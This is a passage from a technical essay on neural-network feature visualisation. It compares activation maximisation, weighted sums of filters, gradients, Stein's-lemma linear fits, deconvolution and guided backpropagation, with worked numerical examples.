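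The 2 by 2 patch from the earlier weighted-sum example shows why. Its unit had weights of 0.9 to a vertical edge, 0.8 to a horizontal edge and −0.1 to a diagonal. With ReLUs and no biases, the unit's best image is a rescaled copy of (1.7, −0.1, 0.1, −1.7), the weighted sum of the two edges alone. The diagonal contributes nothing because suppressing it further has no effect once its ReLU is at zero. Changing its weight from −0.1 to −0.9 therefore leaves the best image the same, but lowers the unit's response to the diagonal from −0.4 to −3.6. The full weighted sum changes to (0.8, 0.8, 1.0, −2.6), which correctly predicts −3.6 for the diagonal but also predicts 3.6 for the reversed diagonal, where the real response is 0.

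Hesse and colleagues found such inhibition in trained classifiers too. For each unit in the VGG19 layer they tested, they pasted a small patch into a corner of the 100 images that activated the unit most. The average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a patch chosen for its low activation. In neuroscience, *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes visual neurons suppressed by particular features, and characterises each neuron by both its least and most activating images.

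#### Predicting other responses

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for neural networks in general, the images that produce a unit's strongest and weakest responses, together with those responses, are not enough to predict its response to other images. For any unit, a different one exists with the same two images and the same two responses. Whatever rule a viewer uses, its prediction for some image will be wrong for this other unit by at least half the difference between the two responses, so always guessing the midpoint would do no worse.

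The problem can arise even without activation functions. Take two units with two pixels, each between 0 and 1:

| | Image (1, 0) | Image (0, 1) | Image (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (0.9, −0.1), bias 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Weights (0.1, −0.9), bias 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Both units respond most to (1, 0) and least to (0, 1), but they respond very differently to (1, 1). They share the same best and worst images because, with limits on the pixels, every pixel goes to one end of its range and only the sign of its weight matters. If the norm of the image were fixed instead, each unit's best image would be proportional to its weights, and the two images would differ. This may be why Erhan and colleagues got worse results when they restricted the pixels to values between 0 and 1.

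The proof covers the worst case, and trained units may be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues cite experiments by Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and others, in which people saw optimised images for a unit and had to choose which of two photographs would activate it strongly. Participants did better than chance, and better still when they saw strongly activating photographs instead of optimised images.

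Even success at this task may overstate what people understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the weakly activating images all show corn. A participant can rule out the photograph of corn and choose the other one without knowing what the unit responds to.

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) replaced the search for a maximum with a method closer to sampling with a unit held on. They use an image generator to sample natural images, weighting the probability of each image x by a factor proportional to exp(βs(x)), where s(x) is the activation and β sets the strength of the effect. Holding a unit on in a deep belief network similarly weights each image by the unit's probability of being on. For a sigmoid unit that is rarely on, that probability is close to exp(a), where a is the unit's summed input.

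Four people rated sets of images for 100 features of a modern vision network, without knowing which method had produced each set. On a scale from 1 to 4 for how clearly the images showed a shared concept, the samples averaged 2.92 and a recent form of activation maximisation averaged 1.92. These ratings don't show which images describe the features more accurately.

Geirhos and colleagues found some evidence that activation maximisation works better on units that behave more linearly. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started the search from strongly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps. Units whose gradient turned less at the start were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. They found no such relationship for how far the whole search strayed from a straight line.

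## When the weighted sum points along the gradient

Activation maximisation and the weighted sum gave Erhan and colleagues different pictures of the same units, but the calculations are closely related. Activation maximisation moves an image along the gradient. For a second-layer unit, the gradient is also a weighted sum of first-layer filters, except that each connection weight is multiplied by the slope of the corresponding first-layer unit's activation function. Erhan and colleagues noted this and concluded that the two directions roughly agree if the first-layer units do not saturate. More exactly, the directions agree when the slopes are equal, whether they are large or small.

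### The gradient of a second-layer unit

Take a second-layer unit with connection weights v₁, …, vₙ to first-layer units with filters w₁, …, wₙ and biases b₁, …, bₙ. Leaving out its own bias, its summed input is

h(x) = v₁s₁ + … + vₙsₙ, where sᵢ = sigmoid(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Now change the image by a small amount δ. The total of first-layer unit i changes by wᵢ · δ. Its output changes by that amount times dᵢ, the slope of the sigmoid at the current total, which is

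dᵢ = sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)

The slope is 0.25 when the output is 0.5, and about 0.02 when the output is 0.02 or 0.98. The connection then multiplies the change by vᵢ. Adding up all the connections gives

change in h = (v₁d₁w₁ + … + vₙdₙwₙ) · δ

The sum in brackets is the gradient. In matrix form it is v'DW, where D is the diagonal matrix of slopes. The weighted sum p = v'W is the same product without D. Since the slopes depend on the image, the gradient changes from one image to the next, while p stays the same.

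### Equal slopes keep the direction

If every slope has the same value d, the gradient is d times p, so the two differ only in length. This holds even when the first-layer units are all equally saturated. With every first-layer output at 0.98, the gradient is about 13 times shorter than with every output at 0.5, but it still points along p.

Unequal slopes usually bend the gradient away from p. Writing d̄ for the mean slope, the gradient splits into two parts:

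v'DW = d̄p + Σᵢ vᵢ(dᵢ − d̄)wᵢ

The last term is the error. A unit contributes to it only if its slope differs from the mean and its connection weight is not close to zero. The contributions can also cancel, so equal slopes are sufficient for the weighted sum to point along the gradient, but not always necessary. They are necessary if every connection weight is non-zero and no filter is a weighted sum of the others. The network that Lee and colleagues trained had 400 filters for 196 pixels, so many of its filters were weighted sums of others. Some sets of unequal slopes would therefore have left the direction unchanged.

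An example with two pixels shows the size of the effect. The filters are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the biases are zero, and the connection weights are 2 and 1, so p = (2, 1). The last column gives the cosine of the angle between the gradient and p, which is 1 if they have the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

| Image | Slopes | Gradient | Cosine with p |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.25, 0.25 | (0.50, 0.25) | 1 |
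| (2, 0) | 0.10, 0.25 | (0.21, 0.25) | 0.92 |
| (4, 0) | 0.018, 0.25 | (0.035, 0.25) | 0.57 |
| (0, 4) | 0.25, 0.018 | (0.50, 0.018) | 0.91 |
| (4, 4) | 0.018, 0.018 | (0.035, 0.018) | 1 |

At (4, 0) the mean slope is 0.134, so d̄p is (0.268, 0.134). The error is (−0.232, 0.116), and adding the two gives the gradient in the table. The unit with the larger connection weight has saturated, which removes most of its filter's contribution to the gradient. At (0, 4) the unit with the smaller weight has saturated instead, and the weighted sum points much closer to the gradient. At (4, 4) both units have saturated, and the weighted sum points exactly along the gradient.

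Erhan and colleagues' condition still works as a rule of thumb. If the filters are perpendicular to each other and the largest slope is r times the smallest, the cosine is at least 2√r / (1 + r). If all the outputs lie between 0.11 and 0.89, the slopes lie between about 0.1 and 0.25, and the cosine is at least about 0.90. If some units are at 0.02 and others at 0.5, r is about 13 and the cosine can fall to 0.52.

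#### Slopes in a sparse network

Outputs of 0.02 and 0.5 are realistic for Lee and colleagues' network, where the target for the average first-layer output was 0.02. An image that leaves all 400 units at exactly 0.02 gives a gradient along p, even though almost the whole layer is close to saturation. Raising one unit to 0.5 multiplies its slope by 13.

A corner unit might have weights of 1 to three perpendicular edge filters and negligible weights to the rest. If the image contains only one of the three edges, at a contrast that brings its unit to 0.5 while the other two stay at 0.02, the gradient consists mostly of that edge and has a cosine of 0.66 with p. Raising the contrast until the unit reaches 0.98 brings its slope back down to 0.02, so the three slopes are equal again and the gradient points along p.

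Lee and colleagues' tests used contrasts where the slopes vary a lot. They scaled the stimuli so that the top 0.5% of single bars, over all positions and orientations, brought first-layer units above 0.5. Their machine divides by σ², with σ set to 0.4, which multiplies all the first-layer slopes by 6.25 but does not affect the direction.

Small connection weights make the direction more stable. Suppose the corner unit also has 397 weights of size 0.01, and an image brings eight of these weakly connected units to 0.5 while all other units stay at 0.02. Each of the eight filters then has a coefficient of 0.0025 in the gradient, while each of the three main edges has about 0.02. The main edges still dominate the gradient, even though their units have smaller slopes.

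### From the first step to the final image

With zero biases, an image whose pixels are all zero gives every first-layer unit a total input of 0 and a slope of 0.25. The gradient there is exactly p/4, so a search that starts from that image takes its first step along the weighted sum.

Later steps need not follow the weighted sum, p. In the two-pixel example, the first step leads from (0, 0) towards (2, 1). At (2, 1) the slopes are 0.10 and 0.20, and the gradient is about (0.21, 0.20), whose cosine with p is 0.96. In Erhan and colleagues' searches, even the first step was not guaranteed to follow the weighted sum, because the searches started from random pixels and the networks had trained biases.

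The end of the search also has a simple description. At the best image of a given norm, no small change that keeps the norm can raise the activation, so the gradient must point along the image itself. The best image x* is therefore proportional to

v₁d₁w₁ + … + vₙdₙwₙ

with the slopes taken at x*. In other words, activation maximisation also produces a weighted sum of first-layer filters, but with coefficients that take saturation into account.

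In the two-pixel example, the best image with the same norm as (2, 1) is about (1.83, 1.29). With a norm of 8, it is about (5.9, 5.4). At that norm, the more strongly connected unit is close to its maximum output, so brightening the other pixel increases the deep unit's activation more. In general, saturation gives weakly connected filters a larger share of the final image than they have in p. This may be one reason why Erhan and colleagues' weighted sums seemed to contain only some of the parts that activation maximisation found. Another may be that the sums included only 100 filters.

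### Truncation is a separate error

Erhan and colleagues' argument has two steps. The gradient points roughly along v'W, and the terms with the largest connection weights approximate v'W. The second step has nothing to do with slopes. If the picture keeps only some of the filters, its difference from the gradient is

v'DW − d̄(sum of kept terms) = Σᵢ vᵢ(dᵢ − d̄)wᵢ + d̄(sum of dropped terms)

The slope error depends on the image, but the truncation error, apart from the factor d̄, depends only on the weights, so it can be computed once for each unit.

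For perpendicular filters of equal length, the calculation is short. The dot product of the truncated sum with the full sum is the total of the kept squared weights, times the squared length of a filter. Dividing by the two norms gives

cosine = √(kept squared weights / all squared weights)

Keeping 100 of 400 equal weights gives a cosine of √0.25 = 0.5. If the 400 weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, the 100 largest in magnitude account for about 72% of the total squared weight, and the cosine is 0.85. In the earlier example with 397 small weights, keeping only the three weights of 1 gives a cosine of 0.99 if the small weights are 0.01 and 0.87 if they are 0.05.

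Erhan and colleagues complained that there was no clear way to choose the number of filters automatically. The formula suggests one, which is to keep adding filters until they hold a chosen share of the squared weight. A share of 81%, for example, guarantees a cosine of 0.9 if the filters are perpendicular, but Lee and colleagues had too many filters for them all to be perpendicular.

#### Overlapping filters

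Truncation can be much less harmful when filters overlap, meaning their dot products are not zero. Suppose 400 filters of equal length all have weight 1, and any two of them have a cosine of 0.1. The sum of any 100 then has a cosine of 0.97 with the full sum, compared with 0.5 if the filters didn't overlap. The cosine is higher because the kept filters already contain much of what the dropped ones would add.

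It can also make truncation much worse, when large terms nearly cancel:

| | Filter | Connection weight | Weighted filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Unit 2 | (0.96, 0.28) | −1 | (−0.96, −0.28) |
| Unit 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.3 | (0.18, 0.24) |
| Sum of the two largest terms | | | (0.04, −0.28) |
| Sum of all three | | | (0.22, −0.04) |

The two largest weights account for 96% of the squared weight, so the formula for perpendicular filters gives a cosine of 0.98. The actual cosine is 0.32 because the first two filters are so similar that their difference is small, and the third filter therefore has a larger effect than expected from its weight.

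Unequal slopes cause the same problem. With only the first two units, whose slopes are 0.25 and 0.125, the gradient is (0.13, −0.035), the weighted sum is (0.04, −0.28), and the cosine between them is 0.39. If the filters were perpendicular, a factor of two between the slopes could not bring the cosine below 0.94. When the picture depends on a small difference between large terms, a modest change in the slopes can produce a very different picture.

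When filters overlap, the truncation error can still be computed exactly from the weights. The matrix WW' contains the dot product of every pair of filters, which makes it possible to calculate the norms of both sums and their dot product for any k.

### ReLUs and active units

A ReLU has a slope of 1 when its total input is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the gradient is the sum of vᵢwᵢ over only the active units. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) describes such a network as linear once an image has determined which units are active. A large enough change to the image changes which units are active.

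The gradient of a ReLU network is a truncated weighted sum, but the image determines which filters stay, regardless of the size of their connection weights. If the filters are perpendicular and equal in length, the cosine between the gradient and the full weighted sum p is again the square root of the active units' share of the total squared connection weight.

The earlier 2 by 2 example has three such filters, with weights of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.1. A light pixel at the top left activates all three units, so the gradient is the full weighted sum. A light pixel at the bottom right activates only the diagonal unit, which holds 0.7% of the squared weight, so the cosine between the gradient and the weighted sum drops to 0.08, making them almost perpendicular.

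Glorot and colleagues report that about half of the hidden units output zero after random initialisation. They also trained 200 networks on handwritten digits with different penalties on activity, and accuracy did not fall until around 85% of the outputs were zero. If all the connection weights were equal and the filters perpendicular, the cosine between the gradient and the weighted sum would be 0.71 with half of the units active and 0.39 with 15% active. Sparse activity can therefore make the two point in different directions without reducing the network's accuracy.

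Truncating by weight as well makes the agreement worse if the active units are unrelated to the ones kept. Suppose 400 units have equal weights, the picture includes 100 of them, and the image activates 200, including 50 of those in the picture. The cosine between the picture and the gradient is then 50 / √(100 × 200), or about 0.35. This is the product of 0.5, the cosine with truncation alone, and 0.71, the cosine with inactive units alone.

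Two results for sigmoids do not hold for ReLUs. Equally saturated sigmoids still give a small gradient along the weighted sum, but if every ReLU is inactive, the gradient is zero. And with zero biases, a blank image gives every ReLU an input of exactly zero, where the ReLU's slope is undefined. The first step then depends on which units that step would activate.

### Averaging the gradient over many images

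Since the gradient changes from image to image, one way to get a single picture is to average it. Averaging leaves the filters and connection weights alone and affects only the slopes:

average gradient = Σᵢ vᵢ × (average slope of unit i) × wᵢ

This holds for any collection of images. The weighted sum has the same direction as the average gradient if all the average slopes are equal, even if the slopes are unequal on every image. For ReLUs, the average slope is the share of images on which the unit is active, so p has the right direction on average if every first-layer unit is active equally often. A sparsity target like Lee and colleagues', which pushes all first-layer units towards the same average output, would have roughly this effect in a ReLU network. Such a target is less reliable for sigmoids, because two units with the same average output can have different average slopes. A unit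 that is always at 0.02 has an average slope of 0.02, while one that is at 1 for 2% of images and at 0 for the rest has an average slope of 0.

#### The best linear fit for Gaussian images

When the pixel values follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, extended to many variables), the average gradient is also the best linear approximation to the unit. The result goes back to Julian Bussgang, who in 1952 studied what happens to a random signal in a non-linear device. Demir and Björnson (2020), in *The Bussgang Decomposition of Non-Linear Systems*, write the output U(x) of such a device as

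U(x) = Bx + distortion

where the distortion is uncorrelated with x. The factor B is the average of U(x)x divided by the variance C of x. For a bell curve with mean zero, the derivative of the density at x is −x/C times the density. Multiplying U(x) by x/C and averaging is therefore the same as averaging U(x) against minus the derivative of the density, and integration by parts turns this into the average slope of U. So B is the average slope.

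Demir and Björnson extend the decomposition to many signals that each pass through their own device, as in a layer of units. Each output equals its input times its own average slope, plus distortion. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, use Stein's lemma, the corresponding result in statistics, to find the best linear fit to a network with one hidden layer. The coefficient of each filter is vᵢ times its unit's average slope, even if the pixels are correlated.

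For a ReLU, the average slope is Φ(μ/τ), where μ and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's total, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. If the images have mean zero and the biases are zero, every average slope is 0.5, so the weighted sum points in exactly the same direction as the best linear fit, whatever the filters are. But a unit whose bias is one standard deviation below zero has an average slope of 0.16, so its filter should count about a third as much as that of a unit with zero bias.

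For other activation functions, the strength of the filter matters too. Demir and Björnson work out B for a device that outputs only the sign of its input, 1 or −1. The device's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, but B is √(2/(πC)), or about 0.8/τ. Doubling a filter doubles τ and halves B, so the filter's contribution to the best linear fit stays the same, while in the weighted sum it would double. Sigmoids behave like ReLUs with zero bias when their totals stay small, because they all have an average slope near 0.25, and more like the sign function when their totals are large.

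Even the best linear fit to a single ReLU with zero bias accounts for only 73% of the variance of its output. The rest is distortion, which does not necessarily average out in the layer above, because the distortions of different units can be correlated. Demir and Björnson point out that nearly identical signals in identical devices produce nearly identical distortion. This applies to units with overlapping filters, since they receive similar signals.

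Belrose and Rigg tested linear fits on a ReLU network trained to classify handwritten digits. They modelled the digits as a mixture of ten Gaussian distributions, one per digit, which makes the fit more complicated than one average slope per unit. The network became harder to approximate with a linear function between roughly 500 and 4,000 training steps, as it learned to use more complex information. But the linear picture of the digit 3 was easiest to recognise between about 4,000 and 16,000 steps. At the end, they removed from the test images the ten directions, out of 784, that the linear fit used. The network's accuracy fell to chance, although people could still read the digits. So the linear fit had found directions the network depended on, even though it missed part of the network's calculation.

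#### Other images, and noise experiments

Photographs are not Gaussian, so the average gradient is no longer the best linear fit, although the formula for it still holds. Demir and Björnson show that for non-Gaussian inputs, the best fit to one unit's output generally depends on other units' totals as well as its own.

A more general version of Stein's lemma replaces the image x with the score function, the gradient of the logarithm of the images' probability density. Sedghi and Anandkumar (2014), in *Provable Methods for Training Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, prove that the average product of a network's output and the score equals the negative of the average gradient of the output. They use this result to recover unknown first-layer filters from labelled data. Their formula also includes the slope of the upper unit. On a single image, this slope only changes the length of the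 gradient, but in an average it gives more weight to images on which the upper unit is not saturated.

Stein's lemma also lets us estimate the average gradient without access to the weights. Averaging white-noise images with independent Gaussian pixels, each weighted by the unit's response, gives a picture with the direction of the average gradient. Neuroscientists use this method to map what a neuron responds to. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied a related method to a digit classifier with 99.2% accuracy. They sorted a million noise images by the digit the network assigned to them and averaged each group. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise, but all ten, used as templates, classified only 25.8% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

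Non-linear layers only partly explain the low score. Logistic regression has no hidden layer, so its weights are already complete pictures of its classes. Used as templates, those weights classified 83.8% of the digits correctly, compared with 47.6% for the averages from noise. Sorting noise by the winning class loses information that someone with access to the weights can read directly.

An average can also be accurate but describe a unit badly. Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits*, recorded 23 ganglion cells, the output neurons of the retina, in salamanders watching white noise. They fitted each cell with a two-stage model in which several small filters, each with its own activation function, feed into one output. In such a model, the average from the noise experiment is a weighted sum of the small filters, as in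 the linear combination method.

The activation functions they found had high thresholds, about three standard deviations above the average input. A ReLU with a threshold that high would be active on about one noise image in a thousand. Usually only one of the small filters drove the cell at a time, so the cell responded if the image matched any one of them. The sum shows all the filters at once, which wrongly suggests that the cell responds only to their combination. The two-stage model predicted the cells' responses 53% better than a model with a single filter.

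### Three layers

A third-layer unit with connection weights u has the gradient

u'D₂VD₁W

where D₁ and D₂ hold the slopes of the first and second layers. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, use a product of this form for networks of any depth, with one slope matrix for each weight matrix. The gradient is guaranteed to point along u'VW if the slopes are equal within each layer. They may differ between layers, since each layer then only multiplies the gradient by a constant.

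Features that cancel in the weighted sum can reappear in the gradient when the second-layer slopes are unequal. In the earlier three-layer example, two corner units with weights of 0.5 combined into a horizontal edge, (0.8, 0.8, −0.8, −0.8). If the first-layer slopes are equal but the first corner unit has a slope of 0.25 and the second 0.02, the gradient is about (0.21, 0.005, −0.005, −0.21) times the common first-layer slope. This is almost entirely the first corner. It contains the vertical edge nearly as strongly as the horizontal one, and its cosine with the weighted-sum picture is 0.72. The same thing can happen wherever opposite paths through a network cancel.

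The result for blank images also becomes weaker with depth. With zero biases and sigmoids, a blank image makes every first-layer unit output 0.5, so a second-layer unit receives half the sum of its connection weights. That sum differs between units, and so do their slopes. Only the first layer is certain to have equal slopes, which is enough for the result to hold for a second-layer unit but not for a third-layer one. The hyperbolic tangent, a rescaled sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1, outputs 0 when its total input is 0. With zero biases, a blank image therefore produces zeros in every layer, all slopes are 1, and the gradient matches the weighted sum at any depth.

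With ReLUs, a path from a pixel to a deep unit contributes to the gradient only if every unit along it is active. Pennington and colleagues show that in wide networks with random weights and suitable settings, half of the units in each layer are active. About a quarter of the paths through two layers are then active, and about one in a thousand through ten. They contrast this with the hard hyperbolic tangent, which leaves totals between −1 and 1 unchanged and sets the rest to −1 or 1, whichever is nearer. If the totals have a variance of 0.1, 99.8% of the units have a slope of 1, and about 98% of the paths through ten layers contribute to the gradient. These figures are for untrained networks, and training can raise or lower them.

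Averaging is also harder in deeper networks. Sedghi and Anandkumar's formula for several layers still gives a weighted sum of first-layer filters, but the coefficients depend on averages of products of slopes. Suppose a path runs through two ReLUs that are each active on half of the images. The average product of their slopes is 0.5 if they are always active together, 0.25 if they are active independently, and 0 if they are never active together. The weighted sum u'VW uses a factor of 1 for the path in all three cases, and correcting each layer separately by its average slopes would give 0.25 in all three.

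## Pooling, and projection back through a particular image

Every weighted sum so far has used filters with a fixed place in the image, but filters lose that fixed place in networks with pooling. Pooling replaces a small neighbourhood of outputs with a single value, usually the largest, so the next layer receives the strength of a feature but not its exact position. The weights then no longer determine a single picture, even if every slope is the same.

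The problem arose in 2009, when Lee and colleagues extended the deep belief network from small patches to whole images. Their convolutional deep belief network learned parts of faces and cars from unlabelled photographs. Later researchers ran a photograph through a network, used it to supply the missing positions, and projected one unit's activation back to the pixels. The results were much sharper, but they may reflect the photograph more than the unit.

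### Shared filters and pooled positions

An ordinary restricted Boltzmann machine has to learn a separate edge detector for each place where an edge can appear. The convolutional version arranges its hidden units in groups, and all the units in a group apply the same small filter at different positions. On a 200 by 200 pixel image, a 10 by 10 filter fits in 191 by 191 positions, so 36,481 units share the same 100 weights.

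Each group is divided into blocks of 2 by 2 or 3 by 3 units, and each block has one pooling unit. At most one unit in a block can be on at a time, and the pooling unit is on whenever one of them is. If the units in a block have the total inputs I₁, I₂, and so on, then

P(unit j is on) = exp(Iⱼ) / (1 + Σᵢ exp(Iᵢ))

The 1 stands for the case in which every unit in the block is off. With totals of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the first unit has a 65% probability of being on, each of the others has a 9% probability, and there is a 9% probability that none is on.

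The next layer connects only to the pooling units, which saves a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues report that a three-layer network was about 10 times slower without pooling, and more than 100 times slower without shared weights.

### Summing shifted filters

One of their networks, trained on natural scenes, had 24 first-layer filters and 100 second-layer filters, all 10 by 10. A second-layer unit therefore has 24 × 100 = 2,400 connection weights, each for one first-layer filter at one place. Without pooling, drawing the unit would be simple:

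p = Σₖ Σₛ vₖₛ × (filter k, moved to place s)

This is the same weighted sum as before, except that a filter can appear many times in different places. With pooling, s stands for a block, and the filter could be anywhere in it.

The filter (1, −1) fits in two positions on a row of three pixels, and pooling keeps the larger of its two outputs. The image (1, −1, 0) gives outputs of 2 and −1, and the image (0, 1, −1) gives −1 and 2. Both pool to 2, so a second-layer unit with a connection weight of 1 responds equally to both. Drawing the filter in the left position gives (1, −1, 0), which wrongly predicts a response of −1 to the second image. Drawing it in the right position gives (0, 1, −1), which wrongly predicts −1 for the first. The average of the two drawings, (0.5, 0, −0.5), predicts only 0.5 for each image and blurs the edge.

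The number of possible pictures grows quickly. A unit with strong connections to three 2 by 2 blocks has 4³ = 64, and one with strong connections to three 3 by 3 blocks has 9³ = 729. Such a unit can't distinguish a corner whose edges meet from one whose edges are a pixel or two apart.

Positions become still less certain in the third layer. In the networks trained on objects, the first layer was pooled in blocks of 3 by 3, so neighbouring second-layer units respond to places three pixels apart. Pooling these units in blocks of 2 by 2 lets a whole object part move by three pixels, in addition to the movement of the edges within it.

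Lee and colleagues do not say which position in each block they used for the weighted sums of their second layer. They also do not say how they drew their published pictures of second- and third-layer units trained on faces, cars, elephants and chairs. Their 2011 version and the corresponding chapter of Lee's thesis repeat the description for the second layer but do not explain how to draw the third. Erhan and colleagues' recursion is a natural guess, but someone using it would still have to decide where to put each filter.

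#### What the model does about position

The network can also generate images, and its rule for doing so shows what the weights leave open. When a second-layer unit is on, it sends a signal T down to a pooling unit, and the formula for the block becomes

P(unit j is on) = exp(Iⱼ + T) / (1 + Σᵢ exp(Iᵢ + T))

The signal makes it more likely that some unit in the block is on. But T is the same for every position, so it cancels in the ratio of any two positions' probabilities. In the example with totals of 2, 0, 0 and 0, a signal of 2 lowers the probability that the block is off from 9% to 1%, but the first position remains 7.4 times as likely to be on as each of the others.

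Only the image, therefore, can make one position in a block more likely than another. With a blank image, all the totals in a block equal the shared bias, so every position is equally likely. Averaging over the positions blurs each filter across its block. This would be a consistent way to draw a second-layer unit from the weights alone, but it would lose fine detail.

Lee and colleagues used this combination of image and weights to fill in missing halves of faces. They set the left half of each face image to zero and sampled up and down through the layers. After a single upward pass, the second layer hardly responded to the blank half. After 20 rounds of sampling, signals from the third layer had considerably improved the second layer's representation of that half.

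The blurring matters more for some data than for others. In his thesis, Lee applied the same kind of network to spectrograms of speech, which show the strength of each frequency over time. He pooled over three time steps and again drew the second-layer units as weighted sums. The images of units that responded more to female voices showed the horizontal bands typical of female speakers' spectrograms. A horizontal band looks much the same after a shift of one or two time steps, so pooling over time removes little of it.

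### Evidence that does not depend on the pictures

A picture of an eye or a wheel suggests that a unit has learned part of an object, but this can also be tested directly. Lee and colleagues trained one network on faces, one on motorbikes and one on cars, and measured how well single features distinguished each network's own category from the other two.

They used the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of selected images that belong to the category, and recall is the share of the category's images that the feature selects. The area is 1 if some threshold perfectly separates the category from the others. If the three categories are equally common, a useless feature scores about 0.33.

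| Average for single features | Faces | Motorbikes | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Second layer | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Third layer | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

First-layer edges were nearly useless on their own, while a typical third-layer feature identified faces almost perfectly. The networks were trained without labels, so this is good evidence that the upper layers learned something specific to each category. Lee and colleagues did use labels to choose how to summarise a feature's activity across an image, which may have raised the scores.

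The scores do not show that the pictures are accurate. A unit might identify faces by the hairline even if its picture shows a nose. Higher units also cover more of the image. With the filter sizes and blocks used here, a first-layer unit covers a region 10 pixels across, a second-layer unit 39 and a third-layer unit 120, so some of the increase in scores may come from size alone.

### Taking the positions from a photograph

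Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, solved the problem of position by drawing a unit's response to one particular photograph. They wanted to understand a classifier similar to AlexNet, which they had trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet. Their tool, a deconvolution network, reverses the classifier's operations:

1. Run a photograph through the classifier and record which position had the largest output in every pooled neighbourhood. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches.
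2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Undo the pooling by putting each value back at its recorded position.
4. Replace negative values with zero.
5. Send the values down through the same filters in reverse, so that each value adds a copy of its filter, multiplied by that value, to the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the result reaches the pixels.

Step 5 is the linear combination method applied to one layer at a time. In the three-pixel example, the switch selects (1, −1, 0) for one image and (0, 1, −1) for the other, and each is correct for its image.

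A unit now has a different picture for every photograph. Zeiler and Fergus drew these pictures for the nine photographs that activated each unit most and placed the matching patches alongside, which showed how much a feature could vary. The projections also helped explain why a unit responded to patches that seemed unrelated. The patches for one fifth-layer unit had little in common in the foreground, but the projections showed that the unit responded to the grass in the background.

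They also used the method to find faults in AlexNet. The pictures of its second layer contained artefacts that they traced to the large steps between filter positions in the first layer. They reduced these steps from four pixels to two and shrank the filters from 11 pixels across to 7, and classification improved.

To check the pictures, they moved a grey square across three test photographs and recorded the activity of the strongest feature in the top convolutional layer. The activity fell sharply when the square covered the region shown in that feature's picture. This is evidence that the picture puts the structure in the right place, but not that its finer details are right, since the square hides everything beneath it.

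#### Three ways back through a ReLU

The deconvolution network and the gradient both send a signal from a unit down to the pixels, and they treat convolution and pooling the same way but differ at the ReLUs. The gradient passes on a signal of either sign if the ReLU was active for the photograph, whereas the deconvolution network passes on only positive signals, whether or not the ReLU was active. Zeiler and Fergus justify this by noting that a ReLU's output is never negative, so a reconstruction of that output shouldn't be negative either.

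In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) combined the two conditions in guided backpropagation. A signal passes back through a ReLU only if the signal is positive and the ReLU was active. This blocks signals to lower units that reduce the activation of the unit being visualised.

The earlier 2 by 2 example shows the difference. The image is grey except for a dark pixel at the top right, (0, −1, 0, 0), and the signals from above are the second-layer unit's connection weights.

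| First-layer unit | Total input | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Horizontal edge | −1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Diagonal | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Resulting picture | | | (0.8, −0.8, 1, −1) | (1.7, −0.1, 0.1, −1.7) | (0.9, −0.9, 0.9, −0.9) |

Only the gradient correctly predicts how the unit reacts to small changes in this image. The deconvolution picture includes the horizontal edge, although the horizontal-edge unit was off. Guided backpropagation leaves out that edge, but it also leaves out the inhibition from the diagonal.

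The deconvolution picture in the table does not depend on the input image. For a second-layer unit in a network without pooling, the method sums the first-layer filters that have positive connections to the unit, each multiplied by its connection weight. Apart from the overall strength of the activation, all information about the image enters through the pooling switches.

### A network without pooling

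Springenberg and colleagues trained a network with 12 convolutional layers and no max-pooling, which made it possible to test pictures drawn from weights alone in a modern classifier. The network shrinks the image by moving some filters two or more pixels at a time. Each filter has a separate weight for each position in its window, so no information is lost about where a feature was. Even without pooling, the network's error rate on ImageNet was 41.2%, close to AlexNet's 40.7%.

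Deconvolution without a photograph produced clear patterns for the first three layers but no sharp, recognisable structure for higher ones. Springenberg and colleagues attribute this to invariance, since a higher unit responds to many different images and no single pattern can represent it. Pooling is not the only obstacle, because ReLUs can also make a unit respond to a feature in several places or forms, as in the earlier example of a unit that responds equally to a pattern and its negative.

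This is strong evidence against visualising units in high layers from their weights alone, but it comes from a version that removes negative signals at every layer. Springenberg and colleagues did not test the full weighted sum, which keeps those signals.

Guided backpropagation gave sharp pictures of the high layers in the same network. It needs a photograph but no switches, because the pattern of active ReLUs supplies similar information. Springenberg and colleagues then put 2 by 2 max-pooling in place of the steps in the trained network so that deconvolution could use switches, but the pictures from deconvolution were still much worse. Since this network had not been trained with pooling, they repeated the comparison on one that had, and guided backpropagation again gave cleaner results.

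### How much of the picture comes from the photograph

A clean picture can be inaccurate. Zeiler and Fergus pointed out that a projection resembles a small piece of the original photograph because the switches come from it. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) applied the methods to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Guided backpropagation still returned a recognisable picture of the cat in the photograph.

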